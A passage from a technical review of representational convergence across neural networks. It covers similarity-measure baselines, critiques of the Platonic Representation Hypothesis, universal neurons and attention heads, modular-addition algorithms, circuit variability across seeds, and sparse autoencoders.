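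Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, which acts like a smaller width. Their baseline CKA is therefore usually lower than the formula gives, but it isn't zero. An "unbiased" version of CKA corrects for this nonzero baseline by setting the diagonals of the similarity matrices to zero and adding small correction terms.

Nearest-neighbour overlap has a much lower null baseline. With n inputs, each of an input's k nearest neighbours in one model has a k/(n − 1) chance of also being among its k nearest neighbours in an unrelated model. This is also the expected score, whatever the models' width, and it is about 0.01 for ten neighbours among 1,024 inputs.

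### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about shared geometry. It argues that neural networks are converging on one way of representing data, a statistical model of the reality behind the data, even when their architectures, objectives and types of data differ. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things.

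"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" first compared 78 vision models by measuring how much each pair agreed on which photographs of places were nearest neighbours. Models that did well on more tasks from a standard benchmark were more similar to each other than weaker models were.

In their second test, Huh and colleagues compared vision models with language models, giving the vision models 1,024 images from Wikipedia and the language models the captions. They then checked how many of each image's ten nearest neighbours were also among its caption's ten nearest neighbours, and reported the highest score among all combinations of layers. The better a language model predicted text, the more closely its neighbours matched those of the vision models. The top score was 0.16, which is about 16 times the chance level but means that fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. They leave open whether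 the score falls short of 1 because of noise or because the models really differ.

The vision models in this second test include CLIP models, which learned from images paired with text, and copies of CLIP fine-tuned to classify images. Huh and colleagues compared these only with language models, so shared ancestry couldn't raise any single score, but a CLIP model and its fine-tuned copy aren't independent evidence for the trend. The first test compared vision models with each other, so any relatives among the strong models would raise that group's average. OpenLLaMA, one of the language families, is a separate reproduction of Meta's LLaMA, not a fine-tuned copy.

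A model trained only on text and one trained only on images have neither weights nor data in common, so agreement between them is good evidence against inheritance. But it is a poor guide to how alike two language models are. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, compared both kinds of pair on the same Wikipedia captions, measuring what fraction of an input's ten nearest neighbours two models share. The best vision–language pair in their layer-by-layer analysis had an overlap of 0.143. Two language models with different parents, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Nvidia's NV-Embed-v2, which descends from Mistral-7B, reached about 0.5 across many early and middle layers. Two vision models reached 0.538.

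The link with ability depends on the captions. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, found that the trend on Wikipedia captions did not extend to newer language models. They also found that overlap falls as the collection of inputs grows if k stays fixed, so fixed-k scores aren't comparable across collections of different sizes. The score remains stable if k is a constant fraction of the collection's size.

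Herbst and colleagues tested 21 generative language models and found a correlation of 0.46 between agreement with a vision model and accuracy on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. When they measured agreement on DOCCI, a set of images with detailed descriptions, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after they shortened the descriptions to a tenth of their length, so clean, informative captions seem to matter more than long ones. They found no significant correlation with accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Agreement with vision models therefore seems to be related to factual knowledge rather than general ability.

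### What survives calibration?

Larger models are usually wider and deeper, and either property can raise a similarity score by itself. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) examined both effects in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They repeated the Wikipedia test on 204 vision–language pairs, with widths from 0.19 to 8 times the number of inputs. Even if the activations were independent Gaussian noise, CKA would rise from 0.16 to 0.89 across that range.

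Deeper models can score higher by chance because researchers report the score for the most similar pair of layers. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 possible pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be above their average. In simulations with unrelated random activations, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA score rose as they added layers.

Their remedy is to measure the null baseline for each pair of models. They shuffle one model's inputs so that images go with the wrong captions, recompute the score, and repeat this many times. Let c be the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed. An observed score s then becomes

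calibrated score = max{0, (s − c)/(1 − c)}.

For example, a CKA of 0.85 with a threshold of 0.80 becomes 0.25. If the reported score is the best over all layers, the score for each shuffle must also be the best over all layers. Correcting each combination of layers separately doesn't remove the inflation from choosing the best score.

After calibration, CKA no longer rose systematically with model size. Its correlation with the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while that of nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues also tried a form of CKA that uses only small distances, and it showed no agreement after calibration. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other but not on the distances themselves. They call this the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis.

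*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and disregards distances, whereas CKA is global and depends on them, so either difference could explain the results. The paper therefore uses a global measure that disregards distances. It is based on each model's minimum spanning tree, the set of n − 1 links that joins all n inputs with the least total length. The score is the share of links that the two models' trees have in common.

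On the same kind of collection of 204 pairs, calibrated spanning-tree overlap rose with model size much as neighbour overlap did, and it was significantly above chance for every pair. They then made both measures sensitive to distance. A link found in both models earned a credit of

exp(−|log d_X − log d_Y| / τ),

where d_X and d_Y are its lengths in the two models, each relative to the model's overall scale. A smaller τ demands closer agreement.

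| τ | Credit if the lengths differ by 10% | Neighbour score retained | Spanning-tree score retained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

As τ fell, local and global agreement weakened at nearly the same rate, and the tendency of larger models to agree more also faded. You et al. conclude that models converge on which inputs are related, both locally and globally, but much less on the distances between inputs.

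Their figures are consistent with shared links typically differing in length by roughly 10 to 20%. Even a mismatch this small could be a substantial disagreement, because distances in high-dimensional spaces often vary little.

The spanning tree is also less global than the contrast suggests, because it always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and those links make up at least half of the tree. This helps explain why the two measures rank the 204 pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). The result casts doubt on the idea that only local agreement survives, but a measure restricted to links between distant groups would test that idea more strictly.

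### Do untrained models agree too?

Shuffling the inputs shows whether two models arrange them more similarly than expected by chance, but not whether training caused the similarity. Researchers can test that by comparing untrained models.

Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, compared 14 instruction-tuned language models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. The models came from eight families: Qwen, SmolLM, Gemma, LLaMA, Phi, Mistral, OLMo and InternLM. Only ten of the 91 pairs were from the same family, so those pairs can't have affected the average much. Usama and Chang gave the models 800 problems in maths, science, common sense and popular misconceptions, and recorded the activations at the last token of each problem. They did the same with randomly initialised models.

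| Models | CKA | Nearest-neighbour overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.864 | 0.592 |
| Trained | 0.612 | 0.435 |

They infer that much of the observed similarity comes from the architecture, and that training drives models apart from a similar starting point.

The CKA figures are weak support for this. With n = 800 inputs and model widths p from 1,536 to 5,120, the formula p/(n + p) gives between 0.66 and 0.86 for unrelated activations. Centring the activations doesn't remove this bias, though Usama and Chang say it reduces such concerns. Their neighbour scores are more convincing. With five neighbours, chance would give about 0.006, so untrained transformers do place the same problems near each other.

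Separately trained transformers could arrange their inputs similarly just by reflecting the words in the text. An untrained model assigns each token a random vector, but uses the same vector every time that token appears. Its attention heads then mix these vectors fairly evenly, so two problems with many words in common tend to end up close together in any untrained transformer. This similarity depends both on the problems' shared wording and on an architecture that preserves it. Usama and Chang's comparison can't separate these two influences, because all of their models are transformers given the same text.

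Usama and Chang also don't state which layers they used for this result, and the choice could reverse it. Elsewhere they report a CKA of 0.944 between trained models in the middle layers, compared with 0.864 for untrained ones. They also split each model at the first layer where a simple classifier can tell from the activations whether the answer will be correct. Trained models have a CKA of 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They attribute a CKA of 0.000 at the embedding layer to different vocabularies, but even unrelated vectors wouldn't normally score exactly zero. A simpler explanation is that every prompt ended with the same token, leaving no differences to compare at that position.

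Even if untrained models are more alike than trained ones, the similarity between trained models need not be left over from before training. Training could have replaced a shared geometry based on wording with another that models share less fully. If the old geometry had survived, trained models should still resemble untrained ones.

Evidence from vision suggests they don't. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) analysed 162 vision models, including 99 convolutional models and 51 transformers, on 22,248 photographs of objects. They split each model's table of similarities between images into 50 dimensions, each of which gives every image a weight. One dimension might have high weights for animals, another for food. They measured how consistently each dimension recurred across the trained models, and corrected for chance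 by shuffling the images.

The most widely shared dimensions scored up to 0.54, about 64% of the maximum that the method's own instability allows. Untrained networks and raw pixels scored close to the floor. Human raters judged that 80% of the most widely shared dimensions at least partly reflected an object or concept, but they could make no sense of 78% of the least shared ones. In vision models, then, the shared structure seems to come mostly from training. Language models may differ, because texts share exact words far more often than photographs share exact pixels. Usama and Chang's result is therefore a good reason to include an untrained control in every comparison of language models, but it doesn't show that architecture explains their similarity after training.

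### Why would training lead to the same geometry?

Huh and colleagues suggest three reasons why separately trained models might converge on similar representations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks narrows the choice. Larger models are more likely to find the best solution, if there is one. Neural networks also tend to learn simple solutions, which rules out many complicated ways of fitting the same data.

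They also give a mathematical argument for an idealised case. A contrastive model learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred close together from pairs picked at random. For two observations a and b with vectors f(a) and f(b), the best solution satisfies

f(a) · f(b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant,

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If umbrellas and rain each appear in 10% of scenes and appear together in 2%, the ratio is 0.02/0.01 = 2, and its logarithm is about 0.69. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one picture and exactly one word. The pictures would occur together as often as the words, so a vision model and a language model would learn the same dot products. Vectors with the same dot products are the same up to a rotation.

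Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and some sentences, such as Huh and colleagues' example "I believe in the freedom of speech", have no picture. If the conditions Huh and colleagues set out held exactly, all distances would agree, and calibrated CKA should be high. Results from Gröger and colleagues and from You and colleagues suggest that real models are some way from this ideal.

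*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) gives a related theorem for models that learn by predicting one view's representation from another's. If two kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs link the same states of it, the solutions for both are the same up to a rotation. Ordinary language models learn by predicting tokens, so the theorem doesn't cover them.

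Usama and Chang found that the models' geometry was more similar overall on hard problems than on easy ones. CKA was 0.897 on problems that at most four of the 14 models solved and 0.830 on those that at least ten solved, and nearest-neighbour overlap showed the same pattern. The models were more alike on the easier problems only in maths. If convergence came from modelling reality well, one might also expect models to agree most where they succeed. As Landau and Keren (2026) argue in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, similar geometry doesn't by itself establish what models represent, let alone that they all represent one reality.

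In *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) develop an explanation of why models that predict the next token might share a geometry. They assume that language has a hidden hierarchy, and that different languages share its abstract levels but not its surface levels, such as vocabulary. To test whether such a hierarchy is enough to produce a common geometry, they invented languages whose hierarchy was known.

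A sentence in such a language starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces it with two symbols, further rules replace each of those with two more, and after four rounds there are 16 tokens. Every symbol has four possible replacements, and no two symbols have a replacement in common, so both symbols in a pair together identify the symbol they came from. Two languages use the same rules near the top and different rules and symbols near the bottom. In one version, a sentence and its translation share the starting symbol, the two symbols below it and the four below those, but the next eight symbols and all 16 tokens differ.

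For such languages, an algorithm called belief propagation gives the best possible prediction of the next token. It first works upwards from the tokens so far, calculating how probable each symbol is one level up, then using those probabilities for the level above, and so on. Where part of a sentence hasn't appeared yet, it averages over the possibilities. It then works down the branch that leads to the next token, using the probabilities at each level to calculate those at the level below. With four levels, this takes seven steps.

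Doshi and colleagues designed a theoretical network in which each layer carries out one step and keeps the earlier results, much as a residual stream can. If u⁽¹⁾, u⁽²⁾ and so on are the lists of probabilities for successive levels, then on the way up layer k contains

h⁽ᵏ⁾ = u⁽¹⁾ ⊕ u⁽²⁾ ⊕ … ⊕ u⁽ᵏ⁾,

where ⊕ joins lists end to end. The first layers contain only information about language-specific symbols, so the geometry of sentences in one language doesn't match that of their translations. The middle layers add information about the shared symbols, and the geometries become more alike. They don't become identical, because the network keeps the language-specific information for the way down. Near the output, the similarity falls again.

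They then trained small GPT-style transformers with eight layers on these languages. Some learned both languages. In another experiment, two transformers with separate random initialisations learned one language each. In both cases, similarity was low in the first layers, peaked in the middle and fell towards the end, roughly as in the theoretical network. Similarity was lower when the languages shared fewer levels.

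The separately trained pair matters most here because the two transformers had no common parent. The sentences in a translation pair also shared no tokens, so overlap in wording can't explain the similarity. Similarity also depended on learning. It was low in bilingual transformers that had little training data and predicted poorly. The theory accounts for this, because a model that has learned only the lowest-level rules doesn't reach the levels that the languages share.

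The experiment shows that a shared hierarchy is enough to give separately trained transformers a similar geometry, but it doesn't show that hierarchy causes the similarity in natural language. Herbst and colleagues also found that two real generative language models often agree most in later layers, rather than in the middle as the pattern would predict. Even on the invented languages, transformers can learn different solutions. Depending on their training data, they resemble either full belief propagation or a shorter form that replaces the whole downward pass with a single step.

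Doshi and colleagues tested one prediction of the theory on real text. If each layer carries forward surface information from the layer before, removing whatever a linear formula can predict from the previous layer should leave more of what languages share. They tried this on Mistral-7B and OLMo-3-7B with English sentences and their Polish and Romanian translations from the European Parliament. In most layers, the remainders were more similar across languages than the full activations were. The test compared two languages within one model, so it doesn't show whether the same subtraction would make the activations of separately trained language models more similar.

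## Do the same neurons, attention heads and algorithms reappear in every training run?

Two models can arrange their inputs in the same geometry without sharing any neurons. Suppose one model has two neurons, one that responds to French text and one that responds to computer code. A second model, trained from a different seed, has a neuron that responds to the sum of those two signals and one that responds to their difference. Taking the sum and difference only rotates and rescales the signals, so the relative distances between inputs are the same in both models, but neither neuron in the first model has a counterpart in the second. Researchers have therefore had to look for recurring neurons, attention heads and algorithms directly.

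### Which neurons have counterparts?

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared neurons across five GPT-2 medium models, each with 98,304 neurons, trained on the same data with different seeds. They ran all five on the same 100 million tokens, correlated each neuron in one model with every neuron in the other four, and kept the best match from each of those four.

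The best correlation can be high even without a real counterpart. In the example above, the French neuron has a correlation of about 0.7 with the sum neuron, if the two signals are independent and equally strong. Gurnee and colleagues therefore also correlated each neuron with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer of the other model. These mixtures keep the layer's information but not its division into neurons. If ρ(i, j) is the correlation between neurons i and j, the excess correlation of neuron i is

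ϱᵢ = average over the other models of [max over neurons j of ρ(i, j) − max over mixtures r of ρ(i, r)].

A neuron gets a high score only if the other models also have single neurons devoted to the same signal. Gurnee and colleagues counted a neuron as universal if its excess correlation was above 0.5, a threshold they don't claim is principled. They found 1,253 universal neurons, or about 1.3%. The share was 4.16% in GPT-2 small and 1.26% in Pythia-160M. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the share may fall as models grow, but Pythia-160M has the same number of layers and heads as GPT-2 small, so size doesn't explain the gap between those two.

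The few universal neurons recur reliably. For a typical universal neuron, its best match in the most similar copy scored only about 0.1 higher than its best match in the least similar copy. Matching neurons also tended to be at similar depths.

Most of these universal neurons are easy to describe. The most common type responds to one particular word or piece of a word and is found mainly in the first two layers. For 18 of the 26 letters, some neurons respond most to the letter itself and less strongly to tokens that begin with it. Other universal neurons respond to the previous token (one detects whether it is a comma), to the position in the text, to grammatical features such as plurals and negation, or to topics such as medicine or places in Canada.

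Other neurons are easier to recognise by their effects. One raises the scores of tokens that represent years, and another lowers the scores of tokens that contain an open parenthesis. A few control how confident the model's predictions are by writing a large vector that favours no particular token. The final normalisation step then shrinks everything else in the residual stream, which spreads probability more evenly across tokens.

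Gurnee and colleagues also looked at how all the neurons in each model affect the output, including those without counterparts in the other models. From about the middle of the network onwards, neurons that promote a set of related tokens became more common. Near the end, neurons that suppress such sets outnumbered them. This pattern was nearly the same in all five models, so the kinds of neuron and their rough positions recurred much more widely than individual neurons did.

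The remaining 95 to 99% of neurons may carry the same signals in different models, but mixed differently. Their inputs to the nonlinear function follow a bell curve, as one would expect if each neuron mixed many signals. Methods that extract features from many neurons at once, such as sparse autoencoders, could test whether the signals match.

### When do universal neurons appear, and do they matter?

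In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) followed five GPT-2 small models through training, using 5 million tokens of text. With the same threshold of 0.5, they found that 4.7% of neurons were universal after 100,000 steps, 5.6% after 200,000 and 5.7% after 300,000. They conclude that universal neurons emerge early, but their first measurement came a quarter of the way through training, so it shows only that most of these neurons had appeared by then.

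The percentages depend heavily on the threshold. At 300,000 steps, 11.3% of neurons had an excess correlation above 0.4, but only 2.4% had one above 0.6. The trend over training was similar at each threshold, so it is more informative than any single percentage.

Over 80% of the neurons that were universal at one checkpoint were still universal at the next. The figure was above 90% in the last two layers and lowest in layers 2 to 5 of the 12.

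Nandan and colleagues then set the outputs of universal neurons to zero, which changed the models' predictions substantially. Doing the same to "all non-universal neurons" changed them very little. This is good evidence that universal neurons matter, but it doesn't show that the others are unimportant. The control group was probably much smaller than its description implies, since it is hard to believe that the models barely needed about 94% of their feed-forward neurons, but the paper doesn't give the group's size. Universal neurons also have unusually large weights, as Gurnee and colleagues had found, so zeroing one removes a larger contribution to the network than zeroing a typical neuron. Much of the damage came from the first layer, where many neurons identify individual tokens.

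### Do attention heads recur?

Bali and colleagues carried out the largest comparison of attention heads across seeds, covering 1,210 models. They trained 24 designs 50 times each, varying the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), whether the model had feed-forward neurons, and the optimiser (Adam or AdamW). The comparison also included five runs of GPT-2 small with each optimiser.

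They compared heads by their attention patterns. For a given prompt, a head's pattern is a table with a row for each token, showing the proportion of attention that token gives to itself and to each earlier token. Both models read the same tokens, so the rows and columns correspond, and the patterns can be compared without first matching neurons or rotating the residual stream.

Let Aᵢᵐ(p) be the pattern of head i in run m on prompt p, written out as one long list. For N runs, the head's stability is

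Sᵢ = 1/(N − 1) · Σₙ≠ₘ max over j of { average over p of cos(Aᵢᵐ(p), Aⱼⁿ(p)) },

where j runs over the heads in the same layer of run n. In other words, each head gets the score of its best match in each other run, averaged over all those runs.

In a model with eight layers and eight heads per layer, trained with Adam, average head stability was 1.0 in layer 1, fell to about 0.70 in layer 5, and rose again towards the last layer. Stability improved only slightly when heads could match heads in any layer. Most heads' best matches were still in the same layer, although heads in the middle layers more often matched heads in neighbouring layers.

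The difference between the most and least stable layers grew with model depth and was largest in the models with 8 and 12 layers. Training with AdamW, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step (weight decay), reduced this difference. AdamW clearly made heads more stable in the deeper models and in all the models without feed-forward neurons, and the models predicted text about as well as they did without it.

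Bali and colleagues suspect that growing weights cause the instability. In all 18 designs with more than two layers, heads were less stable in layers with larger query weights, though the correlation ranged from −0.03 to −0.96. Another explanation is that large query weights produce large differences between attention scores, which concentrates attention on a few tokens. Two concentrated patterns are less likely to overlap than two diffuse ones, so weight decay might raise the similarity score partly by making attention more diffuse.

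### What would unrelated heads score?

Attention proportions are never negative, so two patterns can't have a cosine below zero, and even unrelated ones can have a fairly high one. Take a prompt of T tokens. One head spreads its attention evenly, so the row for token i contains i entries of 1/i. Another head puts all its attention on a single token in each row. In row i, the even head's squared entries add up to 1/i, and so does the product of the two rows. With H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/T, the cosine is

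H / √(H · T) = √(H/T).

Bali and colleagues found that the stability of attention heads across training runs dropped sharply as prompts lengthened from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. But the scores of unrelated heads would probably fall too. For example, if one causal head spreads its attention evenly over the available tokens and another attends to a single token at each position, the cosine similarity of their attention matrices is 0.68 for 5 tokens and 0.30 for 50, whichever tokens the second head attends to.

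Heads in trained language models often put much of their attention on the first token, which effectively switches the head off, as Gurnee and colleagues note. Suppose two heads each put 60% of their attention there and the other 40% on a single token that is different for each head. The cosine similarity of their attention rows is 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 0.69. That is about as high as the average head scores in the least stable layer, even though these two heads have only their attention to the first token in common.

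Picking the best match raises the baseline further, because the highest of eight scores is at least as high as a typical one. This may be why the gap between layers was somewhat smaller in models with 16 heads per layer than in those with eight. Two heads can also share a best match, so a high score doesn't prove that heads correspond one to one.

The baseline probably also varies between layers. When Bali and colleagues compared heads within the same layer of the same model, those in the middle layers were the least alike. A head in an early or late layer can therefore more easily match one in another run, even if training hasn't reproduced that particular head. The lower match scores in the middle layers may partly reflect how distinctive the heads there are. One could correct for this by subtracting, from each head's match score, its best score against heads known to do something else.

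The same caution applies to their finding that the residual stream is more stable than the heads. They measured the stream with a form of CKA on 100 prompts and the heads with cosines, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Unrelated activations of width 512 would get a linear CKA of about 0.84 if each prompt contributed one vector, and the version they used has a similar bias. Work on shared geometry makes the finding plausible, but these scores don't establish it.

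Finally, they removed heads one at a time and measured how much worse the model predicted text. In the deeper layers, unstable heads tended to matter more than stable ones, though the correlations within layers were small and noisy. If this pattern holds, ignoring the heads that don't recur would miss some of the important ones.

### Two ways to add on a clock

Two models could also run the same algorithm on different neurons and attention heads. Researchers can check this in very small transformers trained on exact arithmetic, because they can work out the whole algorithm. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) did this for addition modulo 59.

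Nanda and colleagues (2023) had discovered one solution, in which the network adds angles, as in the example of addition modulo 113. Zhong and colleagues call this the clock algorithm. It requires multiplication, because

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.

Attention can multiply, because it scales value vectors by proportions that also depend on the input. A one-layer transformer with ordinary attention learned the clock algorithm. Zhong and colleagues then trained a version with constant attention proportions, so it could only add the two inputs before the feed-forward layer. This version learned a different method, which they call the pizza algorithm.

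A 12-hour clock shows how this works. To add 10 and 3, start with their positions on the rim, 300° and 90° clockwise from the top. The point halfway between them is inside the circle, in the direction of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, which is 1 o'clock, the right answer. For 7 and 6, the halfway point is in the opposite direction, at 195°, and doubling that gives 390°, which is again 30°. The network therefore only needs to average the two points and treat opposite directions alike. An absolute value does this, and two ReLU neurons can compute one, as in the |x| example.

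With p hours and a whole number k that sets how fast numbers go round the circle, let w = 2πk/p. The two algorithms score a candidate answer c as follows:

clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

Both are highest at the right answer, but the pizza score has an extra factor that depends on how far apart the inputs are. On the 12-hour clock, the right answers get these scores:

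| Sum | Answer | Clock | Pizza |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 + 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.26 |
| 10 + 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The last sum fails because 10 and 4 are on opposite sides of the clock, so the point halfway between them is the centre, which has no direction. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are nearly so. The network handles these pairs by using several circles. The network Zhong and colleagues analysed used k = 17, 3 and 44. For two inputs that differ by 10, the extra factor is only 0.03 on the k = 3 circle and 0.13 on the k = 44 circle, but 0.93 on the k = 17 circle.

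With each circle isolated, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in this network's output scores, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. The network got 32.8% of sums right using only its strongest circle and 91.4% using three. The clock network got every sum right using three circles.

Both networks could add and placed numbers on circles, but they used the circles differently. The networks differed in architecture as well as seed. Zhong and colleagues found sharp transitions between the algorithms as they varied the network's width and the strength of its attention. They also report that small changes in initialisation can lead to different algorithms, and that a single network can run several in parallel.

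### One algorithm or several?

The evidence from other mathematical operations is also less settled than it first seemed. Chughtai and colleagues had concluded that small networks compose permutations (ways of reordering a list) by the same general method they use for addition, representing each permutation as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that Stander and colleagues (2024) later analysed networks trained under identical conditions and found a different mechanism, based on cosets.

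A coset is one of the equal-sized sets into which a mathematical structure can be divided. Modulo 6, the numbers fall into the cosets {0, 3}, {1, 4} and {2, 5}, according to their remainder when divided by 3. For permutations, one coset might consist of all those that move the first item to third place. If a network can tell which of several such cosets the result belongs to, it can identify the result by elimination. Two teams had given different descriptions of how the same kind of network works, but this didn't show that new seeds had produced a new algorithm.

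McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and pizza algorithms are also versions of one method. The method resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which lets you identify a number from its remainders. If an hour from 1 to 12 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, it must be 1, 4, 7 or 10. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 1.

Since 59 is prime, it has no such exact groups, but approximate ones are enough. On the circle for k = 17, numbers that differ by 7 are neighbours, because 17 × 7 = 119, one more than a multiple of 59. A neuron tuned to the answer 10 on this circle also responds strongly to 3 and 17. On the circle for k = 3, the neighbours of 10 are 30 and 49. Of these answers, only 10 gets the strongest response on both circles.

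Researchers trained transformers and plain feed-forward networks with one to four layers on modular addition, using many settings and moduli. In the first layer, nearly every neuron's input followed a simple wave, whether the network used the clock or the pizza algorithm. Replacing neurons with fitted waves usually left accuracy intact, though the later layers of transformers needed more complicated waves.

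They also asked how many different values of k a network needs. Suppose it picks m of them at random and adds up the waves cos(2πk(a + b − c)/n), where n is the modulus. With probability at least ρ, the right answer beats every other by more than δm if

m > [2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)] / [ln(π/δ) − 1].

For n = 59, ρ = 0.9 and δ = 0.1, five values are enough. If n is ten times as large, seven are enough. In the trained networks, the number of values did grow roughly with the logarithm of n.

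This helps explain why training could produce the same method each time but with different values of k. Modulo 59, there are 29 distinct values of k and 118,755 ways to choose five of them. If a random handful works, the task doesn't force two training runs to use the same one. The choice isn't always arbitrary, though. Modulo 66, networks tended to use values that divide 66, which give exact cosets.

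A description general enough to cover both algorithms leaves out what makes them different, such as the pizza algorithm's trouble with opposite inputs. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will turn up in networks trained on any group operation (the family that includes addition on a clock and composing permutations), but they haven't tested the many cases between those two. They also found that architecture affects how many waves a network uses, though they don't know why. Networks with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes used every possible value of k, while adding a layer or a trainable embedding matrix reduced this to a handful.

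### The circuits that recur in language models

Large language models also seem to share components, and induction heads are the best-known example. Suppose a text mentions "Harry Potter" and later "Harry" again. A previous-token head marks "Potter" as coming after "Harry". At the second "Harry", the induction head attends to the token with that mark and raises "Potter"'s score as the next word. The induction head has to be in a later layer because it uses the previous-token head's output.

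*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (Trott, 2025) cites Olsson and colleagues (2022), who found induction heads at similar relative depths in models of various sizes. These heads copy repeated sequences, which is very useful for predicting text, so training tends to produce them again and again.

Trott measured the share of each head's attention that went to the previous token, in nine seeds of each of four Pythia sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights. In every size, heads that specialised in this, called previous-token heads, emerged after roughly 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens. Larger models developed them slightly earlier and to a greater degree. Their location was less predictable. In the smallest model, for instance, they appeared in layer 3 with some seeds and in layer 4 with others.

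The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low and rise once at about the same time will correlate strongly, so these figures don't show how closely the timing agrees. Trott's checkpoints around the rise, at 512 and 1,000 steps, were also too far apart to reveal small differences. He measured only where heads attend, not what they contribute to predictions.

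Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a tiny transformer with two layers of eight attention heads and no feed-forward neurons. In their main run, two heads in the first layer attend to the previous token and two in the second are induction heads. They scored how closely each head's weights are tied to predicting particular tokens. They report that earlier work used these scores to identify the heads of the induction circuit in all four seeds of the model. When they mapped tokens by their scores across all the heads, similar kinds of token ended up in similar places with every seed. The evidence is largely visual, but it fits the same pattern.

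### How many heads carry the answer?

The most direct way to test whether a circuit recurs is to intervene in it. In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) used sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". They paired each sentence with one that repeats the other name, so the right answer is "John". They ran the model on the first sentence but replaced the outputs of chosen heads at the last token with those heads' outputs from the second. If the model then preferred "John", those heads carried the answer. They looked for the smallest set of heads whose replacement switched the model's preference in more than 90% of sentence pairs.

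Five retrained copies of GPT-2 small shared a training recipe and differed only in their seeds. In each copy, exactly one pair of heads was enough, so changing the seed did not change the number of heads in this case. OpenAI's original GPT-2 small needed three heads.

The number of heads needed to reach the 90% cutoff varied across ten training runs of Pythia-160M, although all ten models got between 91% and 99% of the sentences right. One head was enough in two of the runs, two heads were needed in four, and three in another three. In the remaining run, no two heads were enough, and the smallest set that the search found had five. These counts depend on the cutoff, so a tiny change in a success rate can turn a circuit of two heads into one of three. But the best single head succeeded on 99.4% of the pairs in one run and only 23.6% in another, and that difference doesn't depend on the cutoff.

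Some Pythia-160M models released as having separate initial weights turned out to share them. If any of these ten runs were affected, they would look more alike than separate runs would, so the differences between them would still stand. Shared weights would exaggerate the agreement Trott found at that size, but he found the same timing in three other sizes.

Other tasks also rely on several heads. He and colleagues found sets of two to four heads for matching verbs to their subjects and for choosing the right pronoun, but none smaller than twelve for induction. Induction heads may therefore recur in every run, but no small group of them performs induction alone in these models. The number of heads needed for a task also varies between larger models. Recalling a country's capital took exactly two heads in a model with 1.5 billion weights and exactly three in models of the same family with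 0.5 and 3 billion, although all three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

Small samples can create false differences between circuits. When He and colleagues estimated success rates in the Pythia runs from 100 sentence pairs, they wrongly concluded that one fewer head would be enough in 12% of cases, and in 38% of the cases where the true rate was within two points of the cutoff. To compare the ten runs, they used a fixed set of 1,000 pairs and tested every single head on all of them.

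Even within one run, the circuit changed. In the run the researchers followed most closely, accuracy stayed between 94% and 100% from step 20,000 to the end of training at step 143,000. Over that time, the success rate of the best single head fell from a peak of 93% to 29%. The smallest set of heads they found changed size twelve times between checkpoints, ranging from one head to five. A difference between two seeds may therefore partly reflect when training stopped, and a circuit found at one checkpoint may not describe the same model later in training.

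## Can features found in one transformer be used in another?

Two models' features may match even where the neurons they are spread over have no counterparts. Researchers most often extract such features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to reconstruct a layer's activations as sums of a few directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Let h be an activation vector, such as the residual stream at one token. The encoder turns h into a much longer list z, with one entry for each feature, and the decoder turns z back into an approximation of h:

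z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the matching entry of z is the feature's strength at that token. The function σ sets most entries to zero. In older autoencoders it is a ReLU, and training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + α Σ zᵢ,

where the second term penalises activity. A TopK autoencoder instead keeps only the k largest entries. On GPT-2 small, for example, one might use 16,384 features and allow 64 of them to be active at each token.

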